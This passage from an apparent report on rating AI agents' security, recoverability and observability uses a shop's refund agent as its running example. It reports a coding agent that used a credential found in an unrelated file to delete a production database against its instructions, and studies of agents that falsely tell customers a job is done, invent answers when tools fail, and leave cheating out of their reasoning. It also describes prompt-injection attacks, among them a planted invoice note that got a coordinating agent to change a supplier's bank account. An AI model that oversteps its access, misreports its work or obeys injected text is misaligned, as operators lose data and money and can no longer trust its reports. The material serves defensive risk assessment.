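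### The case for bounded agents

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) takes a more permissive view, which is unsurprising because OpenAI sells agents. It accepts that outside text can mislead an agent but argues that enforced limits and independent approval can still make consequential work acceptable. It proposes judging a deployment by what the agent can reach, what harm remains possible once the controls are in force, and the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome the agent can complete before someone or something else must decide.

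OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, so it could pay. But renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI would let the agent process routine invoices and require a separate decision for the renewal.

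Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested how well limits of this kind protect against attacks. Alhindi ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose access controls have machine-checked proofs in some configurations, though not in the test setup. The kernel refuses any call to a function the agent lacks permission to use. The test ran 249 attack cases, three times each, from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated work such as paying bills. Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent could call every function, and in 7% when it could call only the functions its task required.

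All the remaining attacks used functions that the task needed. About half called the payment function with the attacker as the recipient, which a permission to "send money" does not prevent. The 7% also overstates how well the limits work, because the model, the now dated gpt-4o-mini, did not always carry out attacks that its permissions allowed. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, 27% of attacks got through. That test still favoured the limits, because the permissions came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. Someone setting permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

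Attack rates also need to be read alongside how much work an agent still completes. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of web services that agents use, found that designs that were harder to exploit could also remove legitimate workflows. In Alhindi's test, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 68% to 58% under the tighter permissions. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss.

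On this evidence, OpenAI is right that limits can make an agent much safer, but limiting only its functions is not enough if the agent pays people. The agencies' caution is justified for any harm the limits don't prevent. Their advice works less well when tasks are judged by name, because sorting bug reports sounds low-risk but was not in Cline's case. If "low-risk" describes the largest effect an agent could actually have, the two positions are fairly close. The shop's agent could then qualify as low-risk for issuing small refunds but not for accessing customers' data.

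### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

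If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta would not let it operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

Meta reasons that a serious attack usually needs a complete path from the attacker's text, through something valuable, to an outside effect. In its example, an email assistant reads a spam message containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, has no real inbox to read, or can write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covered the theft of private data. Willison welcomed the addition of "change state", since an attacker may want an agent to do harm without leaking any data.

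The shop's agent has all three properties, and removing any of them has a cost:

| Property | Why the agent has it | How the shop could remove it | What the shop would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Anyone can write to customer service | Reduce each message to a fixed category before the agent sees it | Replies that respond to what the customer wrote |
| Sensitive access | It reads orders and draws on the shop's account | Remove the order lookup and refund tools | Everything except general advice |
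| Change or communication | It pays refunds and sends emails | Have an employee approve each one | Most of the time saved on 10,000 refunds a month |

*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, shows how the first option could work. A separate model with no tools or network access reads the untrusted page and answers one question. The surrounding program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the main agent receives only that word. An attacker can still take over the separate model, but can only change which word the main agent receives. In the shop, this would prevent a customer's message from triggering an email full of other people's orders, but it wouldn't prevent a false "yes" to the question of whether the lamp was broken.

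The shop could also let the agent keep all three properties but restrict the lookup and email tools to the customer who wrote in, so that an injected instruction could expose only the attacker's own data. Customers would have to log in, because anyone can forge an email's sender address. If the shop also capped the total refund per order, an attacker would gain roughly what a customer gains by lying about a broken lamp. A strict reading of the rule would still require supervision, because the agent reads strangers' messages, uses the payment account and pays refunds. But approving every 40-dollar refund seems excessive when the remaining attack is no worse than ordinary refund fraud.

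The rule doesn't consider how much money an agent can move, so it treats that agent much like one that can empty the shop's bank account. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and Meta describes it as a supplement to least privilege. It also doesn't cover customers who break the shop's rules without injecting hidden instructions, for example by claiming three refunds for one lamp. *The Agent in the Middle* points out that every call in a sequence may be a normal business operation even though the sequence violates a rule on eligibility or repetition.

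Applying the rule to one agent at a time can also give false reassurance. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One agent read suppliers' emails but had no private data and no power to act. The other four had both but never read an email. Each agent satisfied the rule, but the agents passed text to one another. Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted note asking for a change to the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those runs.

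No money went to the attacker in these runs, because the team had approved each invoice while the old account was still on file. The next payment would have gone to the new account. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted four fields from each invoice, the account did not change in any of the 40 runs. A complaint about a lamp is harder to reduce to four fields, so the shop may lose information it needs if it copies this solution.

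### Disclosure and memory

Privacy needs a separate assessment because a component can cause harm without changing anything. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but if the agent emails a customer's new address to a former partner, the shop can't undo the disclosure. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo its reading of the data or stop disclosure through another permitted route. An agent may also send the records it retrieves to the company that runs the model, so looking up an order can share a customer's address with that company even if the agent never messages anyone.

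An agent's memory can carry security risks from one task to later ones. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examined a family of agents that stored their memory, settings and logs as plain text, without access controls and without removing sensitive details. A later request that read the log could reveal a password recorded during an earlier task. Other programs could also rewrite the files, and the agent would trust the altered contents when it next started.

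An attack can persist in the same way. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that "memory becomes a liability" because a system that keeps its state also keeps the attack. Deleting the memory loses useful context, keeping it preserves the injected text, and a summary may carry the text forward. Persistence also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a session. An instruction saved during a harmless session could take effect in a later one, where the agent has more access but reads nothing untrusted except its own notes.

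The shop can avoid much of this by starting each complaint with an empty memory and loading only that customer's orders. If it wants the agent to know that a customer has claimed three refunds this year, the agent can get that number from the order system instead of from old conversations.

### What people will let an agent share

An agent can reveal more than the people concerned would accept, even when there is no attacker and the recipient is correct. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much disclosure people would accept. They assigned 169 adults in the United States to the role of a message's sender, its recipient, or the person it was about. In half the conditions a person sent the message, and in the other half the sender's AI agent sent it automatically.

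The researchers used 60 scenarios that involved sharing private information against ordinary norms, and most participants judged ten of them. For each scenario, they wrote nine versions of a message with a model's help, combining three levels of detail with three of identifiability. In one scenario, about a survivor of domestic violence, the mildest version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version gave her name, the park where she jogged and the place where she attended meetings. Participants accepted or rejected each version, producing 1,650 sets of nine answers.

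Using an agent had no significant overall effect on acceptance, but it made people less tolerant of identifying information. In an exploratory analysis, recipients were 13 to 15 percentage points less willing to accept agent-sent messages that fully identified someone else. The drop was 28 to 30 points when senders shared information about themselves. Recipients were also about 15 points more willing to accept detailed messages from an agent about other people who could not be identified. The people described in the messages showed no significant shift for any version.

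Participants had no typical boundary that an agent could adopt as a default. In 72% of cases, they accepted some versions and rejected others. Two people judging the same scenario in the same role and condition agreed 59% of the time, compared with about half the time for random answers. Age, attitudes to AI and general attitudes to privacy did not reliably predict where someone would set the boundary. Guo and colleagues therefore argue against using a user profile alone to decide what to disclose, and against leaving the decision entirely to the agent's user when the information concerns someone else.

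These messages were hypothetical and mostly between people who knew each other, so the percentages don't apply to a shop. The shop can still use the distinction between detail and identity. For example, an agent asking a supplier about a batch of broken lamps can describe the damage precisely and leave out the customers' names. Customers who willingly give an employee their details may also object to an agent passing them on, so the shop shouldn't assume they have consented to both.

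### Rating the refund agent's exposure

The shop's agent rates high for security and privacy exposure. Strangers write the text it reads, it can open every customer's orders, and it can send what it finds to any address. The rating would fall to medium if the shop required customers to log in, restricted the agent's lookups and emails to the customer's own account, capped refunds per order and cleared the agent's memory after each case. It would not fall to low, because the agent would still act on messages from strangers and share personal data with the company that runs the model.

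## Recoverability: whether an error can be undone

A shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it can't make a disclosed address secret again. Two components with the same error rate can therefore warrant very different amounts of authority if only one makes errors that can be undone.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Undoing a component's action restores what the component changed, but it is often impossible to reverse what people and other systems have done because of the change. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent cancels an appointment by mistake. A clerk can restore the booking in seconds, but if nobody notices the error until after the appointment date, the patient has missed the treatment. Similarly, a company can delete its record of accepting a supplier's offer, but the supplier may still hold the company to the contract.

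Claims that an agent supports "rollback" need checking, because rollback may reset the agent without undoing its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Resetting an agent to an earlier point can erase its memory of sending an email, but it doesn't unsend the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run continuously and retain memory, found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Some of these mechanisms correct a stored fact, and others compensate for a half-finished task. Mechanisms that undo a completed payment or deletion are even rarer.

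Human approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An employee who checks each refund may catch some wrong ones, but a wrong refund they approve is as hard to recover as one an AI agent paid without review.

Sorting actions into "reversible" and "irreversible" is too crude for most purposes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, therefore scores reversibility by degree. Canada's government also grades automated decisions partly by how reversible their effects are.

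Disclosure is easy to miss when classifying actions by whether they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* has a class for actions that leave the world unchanged and so never need rollback. Looking up an order seems to belong in that class, even though it can disclose a customer's address to the company that runs the model. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring how reversible each tool call is, covers disclosure explicitly.

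### Rating recoverability

The shop can rate each kind of action by asking five questions:

- What state can someone restore? A backup may be complete but three months old, or recent but missing some tables.
- How long would it take? The clock starts when the error happens, so the time needed to notice it counts too.
- What would it cost, including staff time, fees and any good work lost by returning to an older version?
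- Who has to cooperate? A company can restore its own database alone, but it needs a bank or the recipient to get a payment back.
- Can the component destroy the means of recovery? An agent whose credentials can delete backups may cause the damage and remove the remedy in the same step.

The answers can feed a simple estimate of the expected loss per action:

$$\text{Expected loss} = p \times [\,r \times c + (1-r) \times H\,]$$

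Here $p$ is the probability of an error, $r$ the probability that recovery works, $c$ the cost of recovering and $H$ the harm if recovery fails. Suppose an agent maintains a company's databases and makes a damaging error in 1% of its changes. Restoring the data costs 200 dollars, and losing it permanently costs 500,000 dollars.

| Case | $p$ | $r$ | $c$ | $H$ | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
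| Recovery works 90% of the time | 1% | 0.90 | $200 | $500,000 | $502 |
| Recovery works 99% of the time | 1% | 0.99 | $200 | $500,000 | $52 |
| Half as many errors | 0.5% | 0.90 | $200 | $500,000 | $251 |
| Recovery costs half as much | 1% | 0.90 | $100 | $500,000 | $501 |
| A cap limits the harm to a tenth | 1% | 0.90 | $200 | $50,000 | $52 |

With these numbers, the company gains more from better backups than from a model that makes half as many mistakes. Making recovery cheaper hardly helps. Capping the harm at a tenth of its current level helps about as much as making recovery fail a tenth as often.

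The difference between 52 and 502 dollars comes entirely from $r$, which many companies have never measured. Having a backup is little evidence about $r$ until someone has restored from it, and a few successful tests still leave $r$ uncertain. Ten successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would put the expected loss at about 1,300 dollars. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is at least 99% takes 299 successes in a row. Few companies will run that many tests, but even a handful can expose a backup that doesn't work at all.

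A second backup is usually more practical. If two backups each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. The second adds much less if one fault can destroy both. Shared faults also affect the formula, which requires the chance that recovery works *after this particular error*. If an agent deletes the backups along with the data, that chance is close to zero, however well the backups did in tests.

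The result is also only an average, so an expected loss of $52 should be little comfort to a company that would go bankrupt from a single loss of $500,000.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

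The agent found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's API deleted the volume that held the live data without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and the deletion seemed to have erased them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation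 emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and he expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

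Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. When critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he answered that the agent had found the access itself, according to Information Age. For recoverability, it matters more that Crane didn't know which recovery routes would work. Before the deletion, he didn't know that the backups sat in the same volume as the data. Afterwards, he couldn't tell that Railway still had recent copies it could restore. The eventual recovery restored the database but couldn't undo that Saturday's disruption at the rental counters.

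Other Railway customers' cases show that recovery can depend on exactly how the data was deleted. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted through the same API eleven days earlier, a Railway employee said the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally dropped part of a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that this was a very different case, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. Those safeguards did not apply because dropping part of a database deletes data inside the volume but leaves the volume itself intact.

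Backups are still necessary with a better model. Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", July 2026) described an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live environment for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Engineering for recovery

Some techniques keep an error from taking effect immediately, and others repair the damage afterwards. A dry run is the first kind: the component reports what it would do without changing anything. *How much can you delegate to agents?*, by a writer for the software company PostHog, recommends making dry runs the default (Yoon, 2026). A related method is shadow mode, in which a new system processes real work but nobody uses its output. An engineer at PostHog had an agent rewrite the program that interprets every database query at the company. He barely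 read the code, but the new version had to run in shadow mode before it replaced the old one in stages. Both methods can reveal a wrong deletion or a wrong answer, but not how a customer would react to an email.

Write staging lets the component make changes only in a draft. Safin and Balta describe a pending layer between the agent and the official record. The agent writes to the pending layer, and a change becomes official only when someone promotes it. If the change is wrong, that person discards the draft, which leaves the record unchanged. This turns a level 5 write on their agency scale, which is hard to undo, into a level 4 write, which is easy to undo. Staging works best when the underlying system already supports drafts. Otherwise the organisation has to build a separate staging layer and accept more delay.

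A change that is delayed before commitment goes ahead unless someone cancels it, whereas a staged change waits for approval. Delays therefore take less work, but they protect people only if someone notices the problem in time. The agent deleted the PocketOS database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes because his systems went down. A company that was closed for the weekend and lost a rarely used archive might not have noticed until Monday.

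Restoring from a nightly snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state, can lose up to a day's work. Point-in-time recovery keeps a log of every change and can restore the database to any moment the log covers. Restoring can also cause damage. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring a backup removes any newer backups, so someone who picks the wrong date may lose the backup they needed. Railway reduces this risk by staging the restore and keeping the previous volume.

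When a task has changed several systems, a single snapshot may not cover them all. The usual answer is compensation, based on the "saga" that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. Each step has a matching step that counteracts it, and after a failure the system runs the matching steps in reverse order. Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund, marks the lamp as returned and emails the customer, but the refund turns out to be wrong. The shop would send a correction, change the stock record back and then recover the money.

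Designers disagree about how much of the recovery to leave to the model. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the compensating steps when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead records each action in a log and undoes the actions from the log, last one first. The log seems safer, because the model that made the mistake may also be wrong about how to fix it. It still needs a compensating step that works, and in the shop, recovering the money might mean asking the customer to return it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) ranks rollback as the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent, partly because every system the agent changes has to offer compensating steps.

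Caps limit harm even when recovery fails, which makes them attractive where nobody has tested recovery. Examples are the 100-dollar ceiling on refunds and a limit on how many records an agent can delete in an hour. But caps also block legitimate large actions, and they do little about harm from a single small action, such as a disclosure.

### Committing only what the organisation can cover

A bank can't undo most payments by itself, so it needs to know whether it can absorb the loss if one goes wrong. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) lets an AI component assess and propose payments, but allows the bank to commit a payment only after checking that the authority behind it is still valid, that total payments stay under a shared cap, and that the bank's resources could cover the possible losses.

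The last check covers every loss scenario the bank has defined. Let $L_i$ be the loss on payment $i$, $C_j$ the capacity of resource $j$, such as a reserve or an insurance policy, and $x_{ij}$ the amount of resource $j$ set aside for payment $i$. In each scenario there must be an allocation with

$$\sum_j x_{ij} \ge L_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le C_j \ \text{ for every } j,$$

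and $x_{ij} = 0$ wherever resource $j$ can't be used for payment $i$. In other words, the resources must cover every loss, no resource can pay out more than it holds, and each can pay only for losses it is allowed to cover.

The last condition rules out comparing only total reserves with total possible losses. In one of Kurz and colleagues' cases, existing payments could lose 4 units and a new payment could lose 6. A general reserve of 6 can cover either loss, and a restricted reserve of 4 can cover only the existing one, so the bank can accept the new payment. If the reserve sizes were swapped, the total would still be 10, but only 4 units would be available for the new payment's loss of 6. A system that compared only the totals would wrongly accept it. In a test of 576 configurations, this method accepted 69 whose losses the bank could not have covered.

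The system also has to check and reserve the capacity in one indivisible step, as with a budget that several agents share, and here the same step records the outcome. In another test, Kurz and colleagues ran 144 sequences of events, 123 of which should have ended with the bank holding the payment. A version that reused the results of an earlier assessment released the payment in 23 of those 123, while versions that checked again at the moment of commitment released it in none.

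These cases are constructed, so they show that the rules work as intended, but not how often real banks would avoid a loss. The rules also depend on the bank's own estimates of its losses. Even with up-to-date checks, 56 of 624 simulated schedules ended with the bank unable to cover losses it had accepted, because its capacity later fell.

A shop could use a simpler version of the idea. At 10,000 refunds a month, its agent issues about 333 a day, which total roughly 13,300 dollars if the average refund is 40 dollars. If a fault made the agent pay the 100-dollar maximum every time, the daily total would be about 33,000 dollars. A shop that could absorb a loss of 15,000 dollars might pause the agent whenever unreviewed refunds reach that amount. This limit wouldn't interrupt the agent on a normal day, but would stop it after 150 refunds during the fault.

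### Keeping options open, and the cost of delay

Economists have a general argument for being careful with irreversible actions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argues that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Claude Henry made a related argument the same year. All three economists were concerned with land that nobody could restore once it was built on. If people will soon know more about what the land is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

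The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete the sales records of a discontinued lamp. Deleting them now saves 20 dollars in storage this month and 100 dollars after that. There is a 10% chance that the manufacturer will recall the lamp within the month, which would make the records worth 1,000 dollars. Otherwise they are worth nothing.

| Choice | Value if there is a recall (10%) | Value if there isn't (90%) | Expected value |
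|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Keep for good | $1,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Wait a month, then decide | $1,000 | $100 | $190 |

If the shop compared only deleting and keeping, it would delete the records. Waiting is worth 70 dollars more, because the shop can keep the records if they turn out to matter and delete them if they don't. The table only compares averages, so the result doesn't depend on the shop being especially cautious.

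Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision gains nothing unless information arrives in the meantime. If the shop couldn't find out about a recall until much later, it would face the same choice in a month, with an expected value of 100 dollars either way, and would have lost 20 dollars in storage. An approval queue has the same weakness when the approver knows no more than the agent did.

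The losses from waiting can also exceed the value of the information gained. In the example, if a month's storage cost more than 90 dollars, the shop should delete the records at once. The OECD similarly notes that climate damage can grow while governments wait for better evidence. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that a delay may eliminate an opportunity altogether. A scheduling agent that holds every booking for review could cause the hospital patient to miss treatment, just as one that cancels the wrong appointment could.

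Kurz and colleagues accept that, under their model, a bank that kept every payment on hold would never make an invalid one, but its customers might never get their money. They would therefore give each hold a responsible person, a deadline for review and a deadline for updating the customer. If the review deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior, and the payment doesn't go out automatically.

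A pause is most useful before an action that is hard to undo, when a check can reveal something new and waiting would do little harm to the people affected. Deleting an old archive usually meets these conditions, but blocking a bank card that may have been stolen doesn't, because a wrong block is easy to lift and an hour's delay may let a thief spend the money.

### Rating the refund agent's recoverability

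The shop's agent rates medium for recoverability. On this factor a high rating is good, because it means that errors are easy to undo.

Looking up an order changes nothing, but any disclosure is permanent. A refund is partly recoverable. The shop can correct its own books, but it generally needs the customer's help to get the money back, and pursuing 40 dollars may cost more than it brings in. If the shop writes off every wrong refund, an error rate of 1% costs an average of 40 cents per refund, or 4,000 dollars a month. The cap keeps that loss tolerable. An email can't be recalled once sent, and a correction can't erase an admission of fault or a promise of a new lamp. The agent has no tool that deletes records or backups.

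The shop could raise the recoverability rating for refunds to high by holding each one for a day and having an employee or a program check the queue for duplicates. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, which seems acceptable for a broken lamp. The shop could also hold emails in an outbox for an hour, but this would help only if an employee or a program checked them during that time.

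## Observability: whether an error can be seen in time

If nobody notices a wrong refund, nobody asks for the money back, even if the customer would have returned it. Late discovery also increases the total loss, because a component that is making mistakes usually keeps making them until someone stops it.

### The cost of finding out late

Suppose an AI component makes 40 changes an hour to a company's records, day and night. If 2% of the changes are wrong and each wrong one costs 50 dollars, the company loses 40 dollars an hour. The total is

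$$\text{Loss} = n \times p \times c \times T$$

where $n$ is the number of changes per hour, $p$ the share that are wrong, $c$ the cost of each wrong one, and $T$ the number of hours until someone notices and stops the component.

| When someone notices | Wrong changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | about 1 | $40 |
| After a day | 19 | $960 |
| At a two-week audit | 269 | $13,440 |
| At a two-week audit, with half the error rate | 134 | $6,720 |

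Checking daily instead of every two weeks cuts the loss by 93%, far more than using a model that makes half as many mistakes would. An error found late may also be impossible to undo. If the company can undo a change only within 48 hours, about 230 of the 269 errors are permanent by the time of the audit.

Under the formula, an error does the same harm however long it stands. Older errors often do more harm, because people and other systems have relied on them. Fraud by people shows a similar pattern. According to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Porte Brown, frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Part of that gap may be because people who can hide a fraud for five years also have access to more money.

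Errors in AI systems can go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and runs. The errors took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice, which was 10 to 100 times as long as they took to fix. In about 70% of cases, a person reading the system's output spotted something odd, such as a daily digest that looked shallow. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the study can't show how often such checks fail.

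In the 60-day incident, a backup job kept failing because the computer's operating system had denied it access to an external drive. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A company in that position could rate its recoverability as high while relying on a backup that hadn't worked for two months.

### Seeing actions, effects and reasons

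What people need to see depends on what they want to do about an error.

| What people can see | Example from the shop | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | A log entry for each refund | Stopping the component, and accountability if the log also shows who authorised the action | Whether the money arrived, or the customer deserved it |
| Effects | The payment service's records, the returned lamp | Repair | Who authorised the action, and why the agent took it |
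| Reasons | The text in which the agent works out what to do | Accountability, by helping to explain the error | Anything the model doesn't write down |

A log of actions often provides enough information to decide when to stop a component. The shop could pause its agent after 20 refunds in a minute without knowing whether any of them was wrong. To repair errors, the shop needs to know the actual state of the accounts, and the agent's own report is a poor substitute for that.

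*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. A program compared the final database with what each task required. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent told the customer it had finished the job, for example that a refund had gone to their card, when the database showed it had not. Such false reports occurred in about 6% of all runs. The models are roughly a year old and their rates varied widely, so current agents may do better.

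In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the account, only 3% of failures ended in a false report. This suggests that independent checking helps, although Advani had only one such setting, and it also differed from the others in other ways. When reviewers could examine only 10% of runs, the best AI judge reading the transcripts directed them to 13% of the false reports, barely better than picking runs at random. A simple classifier based on word patterns found 72%, though half the runs it flagged were fine.

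An agent may also report a wrong result because a tool has failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents confidently invented an answer in between 6% and 26% of test runs with a tool fault. Sometimes the tool returns a wrong number with a normal status code, so the log shows no error either. The shop should therefore check refunds against the payment service's records rather than rely on the agent's summary. A disclosure may have no effect that the shop can check, so a log of lookups may be the only evidence that it happened.

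An agent's reasons would be the most useful evidence for explaining an error. If its reasoning mentions an instruction planted in a customer's message, the shop knows it is dealing with an attack and not a misunderstanding. But the UK government's AI Security Institute finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. It also reports that models that cheat on a task often leave this out of their reasoning and don't reliably admit it when asked.

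O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. That is a good reason to want readable reasoning, but the shop can't make its safeguards depend on it. Suspicious reasoning is worth investigating, but the shop has only weak evidence that nothing is wrong when the reasoning looks innocent.

### Tracing an action to its authority

Accountability also requires knowing whose permission an action relied on, and ordinary logs often don't show this when several agents share the work. Suppose two of the shop's employees give jobs to the same group of agents on the same afternoon. A support employee asks them to settle complaints, which may involve refunds. A buyer asks them to find out how many lamps arrive broken, and authorises no payments. The agents share an account. The log groups related calls under a label called a trace,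 so engineers can see which request triggered which call.

| Entry | What the log records | Trace | Whose job, if each trace is one job | Whose job, if each agent works on one job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order agent reads order 118 | A | Support | Buyer |
| 2 | Order agent reads order 204 | B | Buyer | Buyer |
| 3 | Payment agent refunds order 118 | A | Support | Support |
| 4 | Order agent reads order 310 | B | Buyer | Buyer |
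| 5 | Payment agent refunds order 204 | B | Buyer | Support |
| 6 | Email agent writes to the customer of order 118 | A | Support | Support |

If each trace records one job, entry 5 is an unauthorised payment, because the buyer never allowed refunds, but if each agent was working on one job, every entry is legitimate. Either is possible, because one trace can contain work for two people and a retry can split one person's job across several traces.

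*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is general. Standard logs contain events, the causal links between them, and facts about each event such as its time, agent and action. None of these depends on which delegation the event belongs to, so reassigning an event to another delegation leaves the log unchanged. Six entries can be assigned to two jobs in $2^6 = 64$ ways, all with the same log. The proof is more convincing than the paper's six-entry example, in which grouping by trace and grouping by tool happen to give the same answer. An investigator may still guess correctly from other clues, such as whether the customer of order 204 had complained.

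Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if, for every delegation, people can reconstruct from its records all the events carried out under it, including those under any further delegations made from it. They must be able to do this without guessing from which events happened close together, even when jobs overlap, agents retry steps and several agents take part. The definition leads to four requirements:

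- Persistent delegation context means that every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation behind it.
- Separation of authority and causality means that the records show which delegation covered an action independently of which call triggered it.
- Delegation closure means that when an agent passes on work or starts another agent, the records link the new delegation to the old one. A search for the buyer's job then also finds what other agents did for it.
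- Cross-system normalisation means that records from different tools describe actions and resources in common terms, with at least the verbs "read", "write", "share" and "invoke". Without this, an investigator needs a separate search for each tool.

If agents can write their own identifiers in the log, a compromised agent can attribute its payments to someone else's job. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway issues each identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and marks an action as unknown if the delegation is missing. Investigators can then distinguish an action that nobody delegated from a gap in the records.

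The design was compared with three ways of inferring delegations from ordinary logs: by trace, by time window, and by a mixture of clues. Most of the data came from a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. When agents read from several tools in parallel, the events of a typical job fell into 35 unconnected pieces, and grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of a job's events. When agents retried often, there were 55 pieces and the median was 4%.

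The mixed method recovered every event of the typical job, but the measure doesn't penalise a method for including other people's events, so putting the whole log into one group would also score 100%. In the workflow where agents delegated to other agents, one of the simpler methods left a median of 10,856 possible groupings. The paper's text gives this figure for grouping by trace, but its results table lists it under time windows.

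The gateway design was bound to score perfectly because it records the answer that the test requires. The score also covers only events that pass through the gateway, which handled 80% of tool calls in the simulation. The measured overhead is more informative. In a small deployment with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, also estimate that questions needing 6 to 14 search steps with ordinary logs would need 1 to 3 with the gateway's logs.

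An agent's log can show that a job has grown beyond its original scope. In one example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read channel. The log would show that the agent opened a new kind of data and then shared data for the first time, with no new approval in between. It couldn't show whether the cause was an attack or an overbroad instruction, but an employee wouldn't need to know that before stopping the agent.

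### When the monitors are wrong

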